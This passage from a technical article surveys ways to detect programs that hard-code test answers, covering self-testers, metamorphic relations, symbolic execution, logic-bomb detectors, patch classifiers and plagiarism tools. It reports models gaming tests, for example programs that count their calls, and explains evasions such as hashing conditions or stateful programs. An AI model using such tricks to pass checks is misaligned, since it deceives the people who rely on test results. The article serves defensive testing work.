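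Let d(x) be the difference between the right answer and the program's answer. If the program passes the linearity test almost always, d must be close to a linear function. If it also passes the neighbour test almost always, d hardly ever changes when x increases by one. A linear function that doesn't change from one input to the next is zero everywhere, so the program's answers must be mostly right.

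Warmbrand gives exact numbers for testing programs that multiply x by y and take the remainder after division by R. The self-tester runs 1152 ln(4/β) rounds of the linearity test and rejects the program if more than 1/144 of them fail. It also runs 32 ln(4/β) rounds of the neighbour test and rejects the program if more than a quarter fail. The theorem is that this procedure is a self-tester with ε₁ = 1/864 and ε₂ = 1/16, so if a program is wrong on at least 1/16 of inputs, the procedure rejects it with probability at least 1 − β.

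For β = 1%, this takes about 6,900 linearity rounds of three runs each and 192 neighbour rounds of two runs each, or roughly 21,000 runs. If the right answers were known, 72 random tests would be enough to catch, with the same probability, a program that is wrong on one input in 16. Some of the extra runs are needed because the method must also pass programs that make very few mistakes. Someone looking for hard-coded answers can stop as soon as the program fails a round, because a correct program never fails one.

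### Hiding which input is being tested

Linearity also lets a tester find the value of f at an input x without ever giving x to the program. The tester picks a random number r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose the task is to find the remainder when 1000 is divided by 7, and r is 345. The program receives 1345 and returns 1, then receives 345 and returns 2. Subtracting the second result from the first gives −1, which is equivalent to 6 modulo 7, the correct remainder for 1000.

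This is called random self-reduction. The tester picks r uniformly at random from a fixed range, and sums that go past the end of the range wrap round to the start. Both r and x + r are then equally likely to be any number in the range, so neither alone contains any information about x. A program with a special case for 1000 therefore can't detect when x is 1000. Hiding the special case with hashing or tangled code doesn't help, because the tester doesn't give the program x itself.

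The tester can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common result, a method Warmbrand calls self-correction. If a program is right on four-fifths of inputs, at least three-fifths of the subtractions give the right answer, so with enough repetitions the most common result is almost certainly right. For modular multiplication, the tester splits each number at random into two parts and adds the four products. If the program is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four products are right at least three-quarters of the time.

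Whether the comparison exposes a hard-coded program depends on what the program does with other inputs. A lookup table returns the stored 6 for 1000 directly, but the indirect route nearly always gives 0 − 0 = 0, and the mismatch exposes it. A hybrid solution with a mostly correct algorithm gives 6 both ways, so the comparison doesn't reveal its stored answer. But the tester can use the indirect route to get reliable answers from the program on every input, including those it gets wrong when run on them directly, which may matter more to a user than finding the special case.

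All these guarantees assume that the program's output depends only on its current input. A program that remembers earlier runs can defeat them. It could return anything for r, save both r and that output, and subtract r to recover x when x + r arrives. It would then return the saved output plus its hard-coded answer for x, and the tester's subtraction would give the hard-coded answer. *ImpossibleBench* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote programs that counted their calls, which shows that models do write programs with this kind of memory.

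The tester should therefore run each query in a fresh copy of the program, with no shared files or network connection. It also helps to mix the queries for several tested inputs in random order. The same precautions apply to ordinary metamorphic tests, since a program that stores its first output could adjust the second to fit it.

Few functions allow random self-reduction. Warmbrand's list includes remainders, integer and modular multiplication, modular exponentiation, and the multiplication of matrices or polynomials over a finite field. The tester must pick random inputs that hide x and then combine their answers with little computation. Subtraction doesn't work for prime counting, because the number of primes in an interval depends on where the interval starts. There are four primes from 1 to 10, but only one from 91 to 100. Most commercial software has no useful algebraic structure of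 this kind.

### Relations for code written by language models

For ordinary software, someone has to find the relations, and this has long been the most laborious part of metamorphic testing. Language models can now suggest relations, but the models make mistakes.

*LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (Akhond and Uddin, 2025) describes CodeMetaAgent, a system that uses metamorphic relations in two ways. One is to reword the task before a model writes any code, for example by paraphrasing it or breaking it into steps. This raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 2 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Rewording may help a model avoid mistakes, but it doesn't detect hard-coding.

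The system also has a model turn existing tests into new ones. For example, if a function adds up the results for a list of numbers, reordering the list should not change the total. When Akhond and Uddin ran the new tests on known correct solutions, the expected answers were right in 75.5% to 93.1% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Tests that the same models wrote directly from the task description were right about 1 to 6 percentage points less often.

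With error rates this high, unfiltered tests are almost useless as evidence against a program. If the errors are independent, a correct program would have a 51% to 94% chance of failing at least one of ten such tests. CodeMetaAgent removes bad tests by running the reference solution, but a tester with a reference solution has much less need for metamorphic relations. When there is no reference solution, a person should probably confirm each relation, which is manageable because one relation can be used for thousands of tests.

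*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hard-coding. An optimisation model describes a decision to a solver as a goal and a set of limits, such as making the most profit with at most 200 hours of labour. Language models often write these models from a description in words. Li and Hai derived relations from established optimisation theorems, so a correct model can never violate them if the role of each number is right. For example, loosening a limit can't make the best result worse.

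They planted single errors in copies of 326 correct models and tested the 6,947 faulty copies. In some copies, a number from the description was hard-coded, so later changes to that number had no effect on the model. This fault is similar to a stored answer, though not the same. The tests caught 60.8% of the copies with a hard-coded limit or requirement and 38.8% of those with a hard-coded coefficient, such as the cost of one unit. They raised no false alarms on the 326 correct models. The rate for hard-coded limits and requirements fell to 37.5% when the tests couldn't use a human-written outline of the correct model.

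Relations that predict only the direction of a change caught none of the hard-coding. If a model ignores a limit, loosening that limit leaves the result unchanged, which satisfies the rule that the result must not get worse. Program B satisfies "the count never falls" over most of its range for the same reason. Li and Hai caught these faults with stricter relations. In a problem that consists only of costs, setting every requirement to zero must bring the total cost to exactly zero. Swapping all the figures for two interchangeable products must leave the result unchanged, so a different result exposes a hard-coded figure that didn't move with its product.

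In the same study, 5,545 copies had errors that, according to the theory, the relations can catch. Of these, 1,321 still gave the right final answer on the original numbers, so a visible test with a stored answer would have accepted them all. The relations exposed 40.4% of those 1,321.

The tests did worse on models that a language model had actually written, because the testing also relied on a language model to label each number in the description as a limit, a requirement, a cost or something else. These labels determined which relations applied. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 models that had given the right final answer. Li and Hai reviewed every case and traced 76.8% of the flags to mislabelled numbers and the rest to real defects. Skipping a test whenever the label conflicted with how the model used the number reduced the 155 flags to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong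 models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

Researchers also use metamorphic testing on language models themselves. They rewrite a piece of code without changing what it does, such as by renaming a variable, and check whether a model's response stays the same. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that do this. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), rewriting faulty programs in this way reduced the repair success of seven models by 4.1% to 16.0% on an older benchmark. The drops were larger where the models seemed more familiar with the original code, which suggests that they had memorised some of the published fixes. A fix recalled from training can still be a correct program, so these results don't show how often models write stored answers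 into their code.

### Wrong programs that satisfy the relations

As with held-out tests, disguising the source code makes no difference, so Programs B and C break the same relations at the same inputs.

Metamorphic tests can also find a fault that small changes to the input miss. In the version of Program D that subtracts 3 for every n from 645 to 1104, all the answers near 1000 are right. But its count falls by two from 644 to 645 and rises by four from 1104 to 1105. A tool that compares the counts for each n and n + 1 up to 2,000 would find both ends of that range without being given any right answers.

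An author who expects a particular relation to be checked can often satisfy it with little work. For example, a program could draw straight lines between the three stored answers and round down. It would pass the visible tests, and its count would never fall, or rise by more than one, from one n to the next, but it would return 13 for n = 50, where the right answer is 15. The product relation is much harder to fake. This program breaks it at n = 15, where its count rises although 15 is 3 × 5. To satisfy the product relation everywhere, a program has to avoid counting any composite number, which is most of what counting primes requires.

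Even so, a program can satisfy all the relations in the table and be wrong almost everywhere. Suppose a sieve leaves out the prime 1009, so that every answer from n = 1009 upwards is too low by one. It still passes the three visible tests, its count never falls and never rises by more than one at a time, doubling n always increases the count, and no composite number adds to it.

Li and Hai prove that their own tests similarly miss some errors. If a model multiplies its whole objective by two, every comparison between results stays the same, so no relation in their set can expose the error. This error is harmless because the best decision doesn't change. They also prove that the tests can't reveal an extra limit that has no effect on any of the inputs tried. Such a limit could matter a great deal on some other input.

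A tester could catch the sieve that omits 1009 by adding the relation that the count must rise by exactly one at every prime. But checking this relation requires a reliable way to identify primes, and a tester who has that can count the primes directly.

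## What can program analysis find?

The sieve that omits 1009 satisfies every relation in the table, but its source code must treat 1009 differently from the other primes. A reader who found this special case would question it, and program analysis automates the search for such cases. Static analysis examines source code without running it, while dynamic analysis records what a program does as it runs.

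Both can find a stored answer even when every output is right, as in the correct sieve with a prefilled cache. But these checks depend on how the code is written, so a careful author can try to disguise the stored answer. They also raise false alarms, because much legitimate code contains constants and special cases.

### Comparing the program's constants with the tests

The simplest check searches the tests for every number and string written in the program. Yao and colleagues instruct their auditing agent to list the values that appear in both places and then judge each match. They tell it to treat 0, an empty string or a standard error message as usually harmless, and an unexplained checksum, an exact expected output or a value peculiar to one test as suspicious.

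The visible tests for prime counting use the inputs 10, 100 and 1000 and the answers 4, 25 and 168. Program A contains only 0, 1 and 2, so it matches none of them. Program B contains all six numbers, Program C matches only the three answers, and Program D contains 1000 and 168. The most telling match is 168, because round numbers are common in all kinds of programs. However, a program could also use 168 legitimately, as the number of hours in a week.

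A small change to Program C defeats the check. If the table stores each answer plus its input, the entries become 14, 125 and 1168, and the program can finish with `return TABLE.get(key, n) - n`. The changed program gives the same outputs as before and contains none of the six numbers. The fitted quadratic formula doesn't contain them either.

Fewer matches arise by chance when the values come from a larger range. Suppose a program contains 200 different numbers and its tests contain 500, all picked at random from 1 to 1000. About 100 numbers will appear in both. If the numbers are random 32-bit values instead, the chance of even one match is about 1 in 43,000. A match between large values therefore needs an explanation, though there may be a good one, such as the value appearing in the specification. Excluding everything in the specification from the comparison would avoid such false alarms.

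Discarding common values also discards some real hard-coding. In the Open Library case, the program reported 1 failed move no matter how many had failed. The comparison would find the 1 in both the program and the test, but a reviewer would very likely dismiss it as a common value.

### Patterns in the syntax tree

A syntax tree represents source code as nested parts, such as an if-statement that contains a condition and a return statement. Searching the tree is more precise than searching the text because the tool can tell what role a number plays. This short Python function looks for an if-statement that compares something with a constant and returns another constant:

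```python
import ast

def special_cases(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if (isinstance(node, ast.If)
                and isinstance(node.test, ast.Compare)
                and isinstance(node.test.ops[0], ast.Eq)
                and isinstance(node.test.comparators[0], ast.Constant)
                and isinstance(node.body[0], ast.Return)
                and isinstance(node.body[0].value, ast.Constant)):
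            yield node.test.comparators[0].value, node.body[0].value.value
```

The analysis finds the pairs (10, 4), (100, 25) and (1000, 168) in Program B, (1000, 168) in Program D, and nothing in A or C. It would also flag a correct factorial function that starts with "if n == 0: return 1".

Similar patterns can find other kinds of cheating. One pattern matches tables whose keys and values are all constants, which would catch Program C but also a harmless table of the number of days in each month. Another matches code that opens a file in the test folder. A third matches code that checks whether a test is running. Pytest, a widely used testing tool for Python, sets an environment variable called `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST` during each test, and ordinary software has little reason to read it. The instructions from Yao and colleagues list this variable along with a more ambiguous one, `CI`, which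 indicates that the program is running on an automated build server. Many legitimate programs read `CI`, for example to turn off coloured output.

An author can avoid any particular pattern by writing the same condition another way. The function above misses `if 1000 == n`, `if n in (1000,)` and `if not n - 1000`. A better tool would recognise all three, but the author could also remove the if-statement from Program D altogether and correct the count on the last line:

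```python
return count - 3 * (n == 1000)
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so this subtracts 3 from 171 when n = 1000 and changes nothing for other values of n. The number 168 no longer appears in the code either.

Some overfitted programs contain no special case. *COBALT* (2026), which studies how models revise code over several turns, separates hard coding from what it calls logic overfitting. In hard coding, the program contains the tested input and its answer, for example in an if-condition. In logic overfitting, the revised code looks more general, but the model derived it from a single wrong test. The quadratic formula is an extreme example that no search for pairs of constants will find.

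### Conditions that almost no input meets

Data-flow analysis follows a value through the program instead of looking for a fixed pattern. If a program copies n into k, sets a limit to 500 × 2 and then compares k with the limit, data-flow analysis can show that the program is comparing n with 1000.

Symbolic execution runs the program with an unknown value in place of n and records what must be true of n for each part of the code to run. In Program B, for instance, the line that returns 25 runs only if n is 100. This condition is narrow, meaning that very few inputs satisfy it, as one would expect for a stored answer.

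Security researchers have used this idea to find logic bombs, malicious code that runs only in particular circumstances. *TriggerScope*, by Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, describes a 2016 tool of the same name for Android apps. Its example is a navigation app for soldiers that gives the shortest route until a certain date and a long one afterwards. Only the comparison with a fixed date looks unusual in the app.

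TriggerScope first uses symbolic execution to find which conditions depend on the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message. It then works backwards from each block of code to collect the conditions for reaching it, and simplifies them. If one branch requires p and q, and the other requires q without p, the code after both branches requires only q. Without this simplification, everything after an if-statement would seem to depend on that statement's condition.

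The tool then keeps only narrow conditions, which compare the time or location with a constant, or a text message with a fixed pattern. This discards broader conditions, such as a game's check that repeats every few seconds. Next, the tool discards conditions that don't control a sensitive operation, such as using the network or a file. Finally, it removes a few harmless patterns, such as a comparison with 0 to see whether a date has been set. The table shows how the number of apps flagged, out of 9,313 benign ones, changed as Fratantonio and colleagues added these steps.

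| What the tool flags | Benign apps flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any condition on time, location or messages | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Only narrow conditions | 462 | 4.96% |
| Only narrow conditions that control a sensitive operation | 117 | 1.26% |
| The same, without the harmless patterns | 35 | 0.38% |

It also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the study, although contractors had written 11 of them to imitate state-sponsored malware. Two of the 35 supposedly benign apps contained something like a backdoor. One, an app for locking a phone remotely, unlocked the phone for anyone who sent it a particular long string of letters. This closely resembles a hard-coded test answer, because the program behaves differently for one exact input.

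Samhi and Bartel (2021) could not reproduce the low false-positive rate in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. The original tool was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. They put its false-positive rate between 17.2% and 24.6%, depending on how many antivirus scanners had to flag an app before they counted it as malicious. They also collected 11,338 benign apps by the original method. The rebuilt tool flagged 3,099 of them, which is 27.3% of the total and 42% of the 7,297 apps it finished analysing.

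About 98% of the conditions the tool flagged in the large collection concerned time. Ordinary apps contain many time checks, such as one for whether a free trial has ended. Samhi and Bartel could bring the false-positive rate close to 0.3%, for example by deleting over 90% of the list of sensitive operations, but the tool then missed 70% to 95% of malicious apps.

*Difuzer* (2021) instead reports how many of the alarms were false. On 102 apps, another rebuilt version of TriggerScope raised 37 alarms, 35 of them false, and found only two of the 30 logic bombs that the researchers had confirmed by hand. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers' own tool, Difuzer, had already flagged all 102 apps, and many of their triggers had nothing to do with time, location or messages. Difuzer looks for conditions that are unusual in any way, and 72 of its own 102 alarms were not for logic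 bombs. It flagged 3.4% of malicious apps and 3.5% of benign ones, so an unusual condition by itself is hardly evidence of malice.

Someone looking for stored test answers has a big advantage over an app reviewer, who doesn't know which date or message an attacker chose. A tester usually knows the visible tests and can ignore any narrow condition that no tested input meets. In Program A, only 0 and 1 satisfy the condition n < 2, and neither is a visible test, so the tester can ignore that condition. If a tester added a test for n = 1, this base case would cause a false alarm.

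TriggerScope uses a list of sensitive operations to reduce its alarms, but such a list would not help a tester check a prime counter, because every branch harmlessly returns a number. Flagging only branches that return a constant would reduce the alarms, but it would miss a branch that subtracts 3 from the count.

Loops can make a sieve look like a lookup table. The outer loop in Program A runs n − 1 times, so each n takes its own path through the program, and the complete condition for the path at n = 1000 is just n = 1000. A tool therefore has to examine the separate conditions in the source instead of the condition for the whole path.

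Narrow conditions may be more useful for showing a reviewer where to look than for deciding whether a program hard-codes test answers. When Samhi and Bartel inspected 200 apps by hand, the tool's output led them to the malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

### How a hash stops a constraint solver

A symbolic-execution tool finds an input that reaches a particular line by giving the conditions for reaching it to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them. For Program D, the solver immediately returns n = 1000. The tool doesn't need to see the tests, so it could reveal an answer that an agent had taken from a leaked hidden test, which comparing constants with the visible tests can't do.

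Program C's scrambling is too easy to reverse to be a serious obstacle, but Python itself may cause more trouble. *ConcoLixir* (2026) studies concolic testing, a form of symbolic execution that runs the program on a real input while tracking the conditions. When the program passes the value to a function that the tool doesn't support, the function runs on the real value, but the tool loses the formula connecting its result to the input. A dictionary lookup or a call to compiled code could cause this.

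A cryptographic hash stops the solver even if the tool keeps the whole formula. For example, a program might return 168 when the SHA-256 hash of a 32-bit number n equals a stored value h.

1. The tool replaces n with 32 unknown bits and follows them into the hash function.
2. The function mixes those bits in 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations. By the end, every output bit depends on every unknown bit, through a formula with tens of thousands of operations.
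3. At the comparison, the tool asks the solver for an n that makes all 256 output bits equal those of h.
4. The solver sets some of the unknown bits, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. For a plain comparison with 1000, every bit follows at once. For the hash, setting half the bits reveals practically nothing about the output.
5. A contradiction therefore appears only when nearly all the bits are set, and it rules out hardly any other candidates. The solver can do little better than try the values one by one.
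6. The solver reaches its time limit and answers "unknown". The tool never produces an input that enters the branch.

A patient tester could still try all 2³² candidates without a solver, but not if the input had 128 unpredictable bits.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, tested three tools on small programs that each had one obstacle in front of a hidden branch. Angr reached the branch in 21 programs, about a third of the total, KLEE in nine and Triton in three. No tool reached it in either of the two programs that used cryptographic functions. Simpler obstacles also stopped some tools. Angr could follow a value through one array but not through an array that pointed into another, and Triton couldn't follow the standard function that turns text into a number. A program could also send the value out through a file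 or a shell command and read it back, which makes the value hard to trace.

These results are old, and newer tools overcome some of the obstacles. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) has a language model write the inverse of any code that the solver can't handle, so that the solver can work backwards from the output. For Program C, the inverse is a single multiplication. For the many pieces of code that have no complete inverse, the model writes a function that lists possible inputs or finds the closest one. Neither would help with a cryptographic hash, because nobody knows a practical way to invert one, and a near miss gives no clue to the right input.

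Even if a program uses a hash to hide which input it checks for, data-flow analysis can show that the input goes into a hash function, that the program compares the result with a constant, and that a match leads to a fixed answer. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest that an app could be rejected just for trying to obscure a condition. This rule would also catch some honest developers. For example, Samhi and Bartel describe a way of protecting apps from illegal copying that hides its checks behind hashes for the same reason an attacker would. A program that counts primes has no legitimate reason of this kind to hide a condition.

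### Evidence from running the program

A tester who has the visible tests can find the hidden branch without a solver. Running the program on n = 1000 executes that branch, however well the author has hidden its condition. A coverage tool will then show which lines ran during each test.

In Program B, each line that returns a stored answer runs in exactly one test. The same is true of "return 168" in Program D, and the test that runs it skips the loop that the other two tests use. Program C doesn't show this pattern because the same lookup line runs in every test. Program A uses the same lines in all three tests and never reaches its base case. If a test for n = 1 were added, only that test would run the base case, which would again be a false alarm. Larger programs would produce many such false alarms, since a good test suite often has exactly one test for each unusual situation.

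Yao and colleagues' auditing agent looks for the opposite, which is new code that no test runs. In Program B, this is the last line, which returns 0 for every untested input. Such code is common when tests are thin. In one patch they examined, for the music server Navidrome, the official test ran only 6.7% of the added lines.

Changing a constant and rerunning the tests is more informative. Changing 168 to 169 in Program C's table raises the answer for n = 1000 by one and leaves the other two answers unchanged. Changing the 3 to a 4 in the last line of the modified Program D lowers only the answer for n = 1000. No constant in Program A can move one visible answer by one without affecting the others. This method resembles mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program to see whether its tests fail. It requires one run of the tests for each constant, so it soon becomes slow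 for a large project. Legitimate base cases and format rules will also produce some matches.

A tester can also record which files the program opens and which other programs it starts. A program that counts primes doesn't need to do either, apart from opening the files that Python always loads. The record would therefore reveal answers stored in a data file, a program that reads the tests, or a supposed compiler that calls GCC. It is less useful for an application that opens hundreds of files in normal use, and it can't reveal answers written in the source code.

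Running time is another clue. Even the fastest known ways of counting primes take longer as n grows, but Programs B and C and the quadratic formula take practically the same time for every n. Program D is even easier to spot, because its loop runs 499 times for n = 999 and not at all for n = 1000. Counting steps is more reliable than measuring seconds, because such short times vary from run to run.

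Constant running time is suspicious only for tasks that need more work on larger inputs. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n can correctly use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes no longer for a million than for ten. An author can also hide a hard-coded answer from a timing check by running the loop and ignoring the result. The version of Program D that subtracts 3 on its last line does all the normal work at n = 1000 and runs the same lines as for n = 100.

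### How small can a lookup table be?

If m answers are unrelated and each takes b bits, a program that stores them needs about m × b bits, however its author disguises them. There are 2ᵐᵇ possible lists of answers but fewer than 2ˢ programs shorter than s bits, and each program can produce only one list. Programs more than ten bits shorter than m × b can therefore produce fewer than one list in a thousand.

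The size of a program would not reveal a table of answers for a typical set of visible tests. Fifty 32-bit answers need 200 bytes, while the source of Program A is about 260 characters long. Ten thousand such answers need 40 kilobytes, and a million need 4 megabytes, which is difficult to hide in a short function.

A 260-character program that gives the right 32-bit answers to 10,000 varied tests is too small to store them, so it must use some pattern that connects them. This is true even if the program uses hashing or tangled code. But the program's size has to include everything it can read, such as data files, installed libraries and anything it can fetch over a network.

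This doesn't show that the pattern is the right one. The faulty loop in Program D is also very short and stores no answers. Hybrid solutions store very little too, because they need entries only for the tests that the general part fails. If a heuristic passes 95% of 10,000 tests, the author must store about 500 answers, which take 2 kilobytes, plus a few hundred bytes to record which tests they belong to.

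Real test answers are usually related to each other, so they often take less space than the formula suggests. A thousand yes-or-no answers fit in 125 bytes, at one bit each at most. The number of primes up to a billion is 50,847,534, which takes 26 bits to write down. A smooth curve called the logarithmic integral overestimates this number by only about 1,700, so a program that used the curve could store just the corrections, at around 11 or 12 bits each.

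A large lookup table can still be smaller than a program that actually solves the problem. The table that Zhao and colleagues found in a supposed C compiler was less than half as long as the real compiler from the same run, so a check that flagged the longer program would have flagged the real compiler.

### Results for each degree of concealment

The table shows what each check would find in the prime-counting programs. "Strengthened C" is a version of Program C that uses a cryptographic hash and stores each answer plus its input. "D with a final correction" subtracts 3 on its last line.

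| Program | Constants shared with the tests | Syntax patterns | Conditions on the input | Lines that run in one test only | Work at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sieve) | None | None | n < 2 | None | Normal |
| B (if-statements) | All six | Three pairs | n = 10, 100 and 1000 | Three | Almost none |
| Fitted quadratic formula | None | None | None | None | Almost none |
| C (hashed table) | 4, 25 and 168 | Constant table | A lookup that a solver can reverse | None | Almost none |
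| Strengthened C | None | Constant table | A lookup that a solver can't reverse | None | Almost none |
| D (hybrid) | 1000 and 168 | One pair | n = 1000 | One | Almost none |
| D with a final correction | 1000 | None | n = 1000 | None | Normal |
| D without its first two lines | None | None | None | None | Normal |

Any one of these checks is easy to avoid, but avoiding one can make another more effective. For example, hashing the inputs removes the number 1000 from the source but adds a hash function that a prime counter doesn't need. An author could combine the last-line correction with a hashed comparison, which would leave no shared constants and a normal running time, but data-flow analysis would still find the hash, and changing the 3 would still alter only one answer.

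The heuristic in the last row passes every check because it has nothing to hide.

### Classifiers trained on overfitting patches

Researchers can train a classifier on programs known to be good or bad, instead of writing rules by hand. Most of this work is on overfitting patches from automated repair tools.

*Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) presents an early example, ODS, which was built for Java. ODS compares the syntax trees before and after a patch and describes the difference with 202 features. Of these, 150 record basic facts about the changed code and the statements around it, such as whether it uses a local variable. Another 26 record familiar types of repair, such as wrapping a statement in an if-condition, and 26 describe the context. A model made of many decision trees then estimates the probability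 that the patch is overfitting.

The researchers trained and tested ODS on 10,302 labelled patches. When ODS called a patch overfitting, it was right 94.7% of the time, and it found 70.0% of the overfitting patches. It classified 71.9% of all patches correctly. These figures are less impressive because 8,299 of the patches, or 81%, were overfitting. A tool that called every patch overfitting would have been right more often than ODS, though it would have been useless. The 2,003 correct patches were also all written by people, so a classifier could have learned partly to tell human patches from machine-made ones.

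*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent classifier. It uses BERT, a small language model that turns text into lists of numbers, and aims to make the model less sensitive to how code is written. The paper first applies 18 rewriting rules that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable, turning one kind of loop into another, or swapping the two halves of an if-statement. It then trains the model to give similar numbers to different versions of the same code, using about 485,000 pieces of code and 1.2 million rewritten versions. Finally, it trains the model to separate correct patches from overfitting ones.

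ComPass correctly classified 88.35% of 2,274 patches for real Java bugs, with 87.50% precision and 88.69% recall. Training on rewritten code accounted for about four percentage points of the accuracy. The overall figures imply that ComPass wrongly flags roughly one correct patch in eight or nine, which is tolerable when about half the patches are bad, as in this collection. If only 2% of programs contained hard-coded answers, and ComPass worked equally well on them, only about one flagged program in eight would actually contain them.

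ComPass might not work as well on programs that hide hard-coded answers. The patches came from more than 30 repair tools, none of which was designed to hide anything, and hashing an input changes the code much more than renaming a variable does. A classifier that sees only the code also cannot tell that 1000 was a tested input. Zhang and colleagues propose ComPass as a quick filter that ranks patches before slower checks, and a fairly high rate of false alarms matters less in that role.

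## Do contest plagiarism detectors help?

Zhang and colleagues trained ComPass on rewritten code so that renamed variables and rearranged loops would not cause errors. Universities had the same problem decades earlier, because students who copy a classmate's homework often change how it looks. Instructors' detectors are free, fast and well studied, and programming contests run similar software to find contestants who share code. All of these detectors look for code that two programs share, so a tester looking for hard-coded answers has to decide what to compare the suspect program with.

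### Winnowing and MOSS

Comparing every pair of programs in a class of 500 takes 124,750 comparisons, and a copied passage can be anywhere in either file. MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), a free service dating from 1994, avoids most of this work by reducing each program to a fingerprint, a small set of hashes that represents it. It picks the hashes by winnowing, a method Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken described in *Winnowing* (2003).

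1. Remove everything that shouldn't affect a match, which here means spaces, punctuation and capitals. This leaves 21 characters, `adorunrunrunadorunrun`.
2. List every run of k consecutive characters, called a k-gram. With k = 5 there are 17 of them, starting with `adoru`, `dorun`, `orunr` and `runru`.
3. Hash each k-gram to a number. Suppose the first eight results are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17 and 98, and the other nine are 8, 88, 67, 39, 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98.
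4. Slide a window along the list, taking w hashes at a time. With w = 4, the first window is (77, 74, 42, 17) and the next is (74, 42, 17, 98).
5. Keep the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie.

Neighbouring windows usually have the same smallest hash, so the 14 windows contribute only five hashes to the fingerprint.

| Windows | Smallest hash | Its place in the list |
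|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 17 | 4th |
| 4 and 5 | 17 | 7th |
| 6 to 9 | 8 | 9th |
| 10 to 12 | 39 | 12th |
| 13 and 14 | 17 | 16th |

Winnowing always finds any shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters (eight in the example). A passage of this length contains w k-grams, enough to fill a window. The hash kept from a window depends only on the hashes in it, so both documents keep the same one. In the song line, `adorunrun` appears at both ends, and each copy contributes the 17 that comes from `runru`. Passages shorter than k characters never match, which keeps common words and idioms out of the results.

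Simpler ways of thinning out the hashes don't give this guarantee. If a tool kept every fourth hash, one extra character at the start of a file would shift all the positions and hide the copy. An older method kept every hash divisible by a fixed number. Insertions don't disrupt this method, but Schleimer and colleagues calculate that, with the same number of stored hashes, it would miss about 13.5% of passages of the length that winnowing is guaranteed to detect. In half a million web pages, they found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters in which it kept no hashes. Winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes on random text, and they proved that no method that chooses from the contents of each window alone can keep less than 1.5/(w + 1).

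MOSS then looks up each program's hashes in an index of all the others and ranks pairs of programs by how many hashes they share. It can ignore code that the instructor handed out. Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the MOSS page, warns that the scores are not proof of plagiarism and that someone must still read the code.

### Token strings and tiling

JPlag, which researchers in Karlsruhe began in 1996, compares the structure of programs instead of their text. It translates each program into a string of tokens such as "begin method", "assign" and "return". Consider this harmless function:

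```python
def bus_fare(zone):
    if zone == 1:
        return 3
    if zone == 2:
        return 5
    if zone == 3:
        return 8
    return 0
```

It has the same structure as Program B. If both were written in Java, the token rules in Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen's *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (2002) would turn each into the same 13 tokens: a variable definition and "begin method", then the sequence "begin if", "return", "end if" three times, then "return" and "end method".

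JPlag compares two token strings by greedy string tiling. It finds the longest shared run of tokens, marks those tokens as used, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no remaining shared run reaches a minimum length, which is nine tokens by default. The similarity is twice the number of tokens marked in each string, divided by the total length of both strings. For Program B and the bus fare function, this is 26/26, or 100%. If the bus company added a fourth zone, its function would have 16 tokens and the longest shared run would be 11. The two tokens left over in Program B would be too few to count, so the similarity would be 22/29, or 76%.

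The two functions are unrelated, but JPlag rates them as identical because it discards the numbers. Such coincidences are much rarer in longer programs. But the numbers are the evidence that an answer is hard-coded. JPlag turns the line in Program D that returns 168 when n is 1000 and the legitimate base case at the top of Program A into the same tokens: "begin if", "return", "end if".

JPlag detected copied code well from the start. Prechelt and colleagues tested it on four sets of student programs, treating any pair above 50% similarity as plagiarism, and it made no mistakes on three of the sets. On the fourth, an exercise with a fairly fixed solution of about 43 lines, it found four of the six copied pairs and wrongly flagged seven others. Functions as short as the prime counters would presumably be even harder.

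### Dependence graphs and disguised copies

Rearranging a program's code changes its token string but is less likely to change its program dependence graph. The graph's nodes are the program's statements, and an edge connects two statements if one uses a value that the other computes, or if one decides whether the other runs. In Program D, the line that adds 1 to the count depends on the Fermat test, and the final return depends on every line that changes the count. A useless statement has no path to the output, so a tool can delete it. If two statements don't depend on each other, the tool can put them in a standard order.

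Searching for part of one graph inside another is slow for large programs, so recent tools use the graph to normalise each program separately and then convert it back into tokens. JPlag gained such a feature, token sequence normalisation, in 2024. Another feature, match merging, joins neighbouring matches separated by a small gap, whatever caused the gap.

These defences became more important once disguising code stopped being tedious. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, point out that a detector works only while evading it takes more effort than doing the assignment. They disguised student programs automatically in several ways and used JPlag to measure how similar each copy was to its original. The table gives median similarities for one assignment, a game of noughts and crosses with 626 student solutions.

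| Pair compared | JPlag alone | With normalisation | With match merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated student programs | 6% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Original and copy with useless statements added | 5% | over 99% | 22% | over 99% |
| Original and copy with restructured code | 14% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Original and copy rewritten by GPT-4 | 28% | 28% | 39% | 38% |
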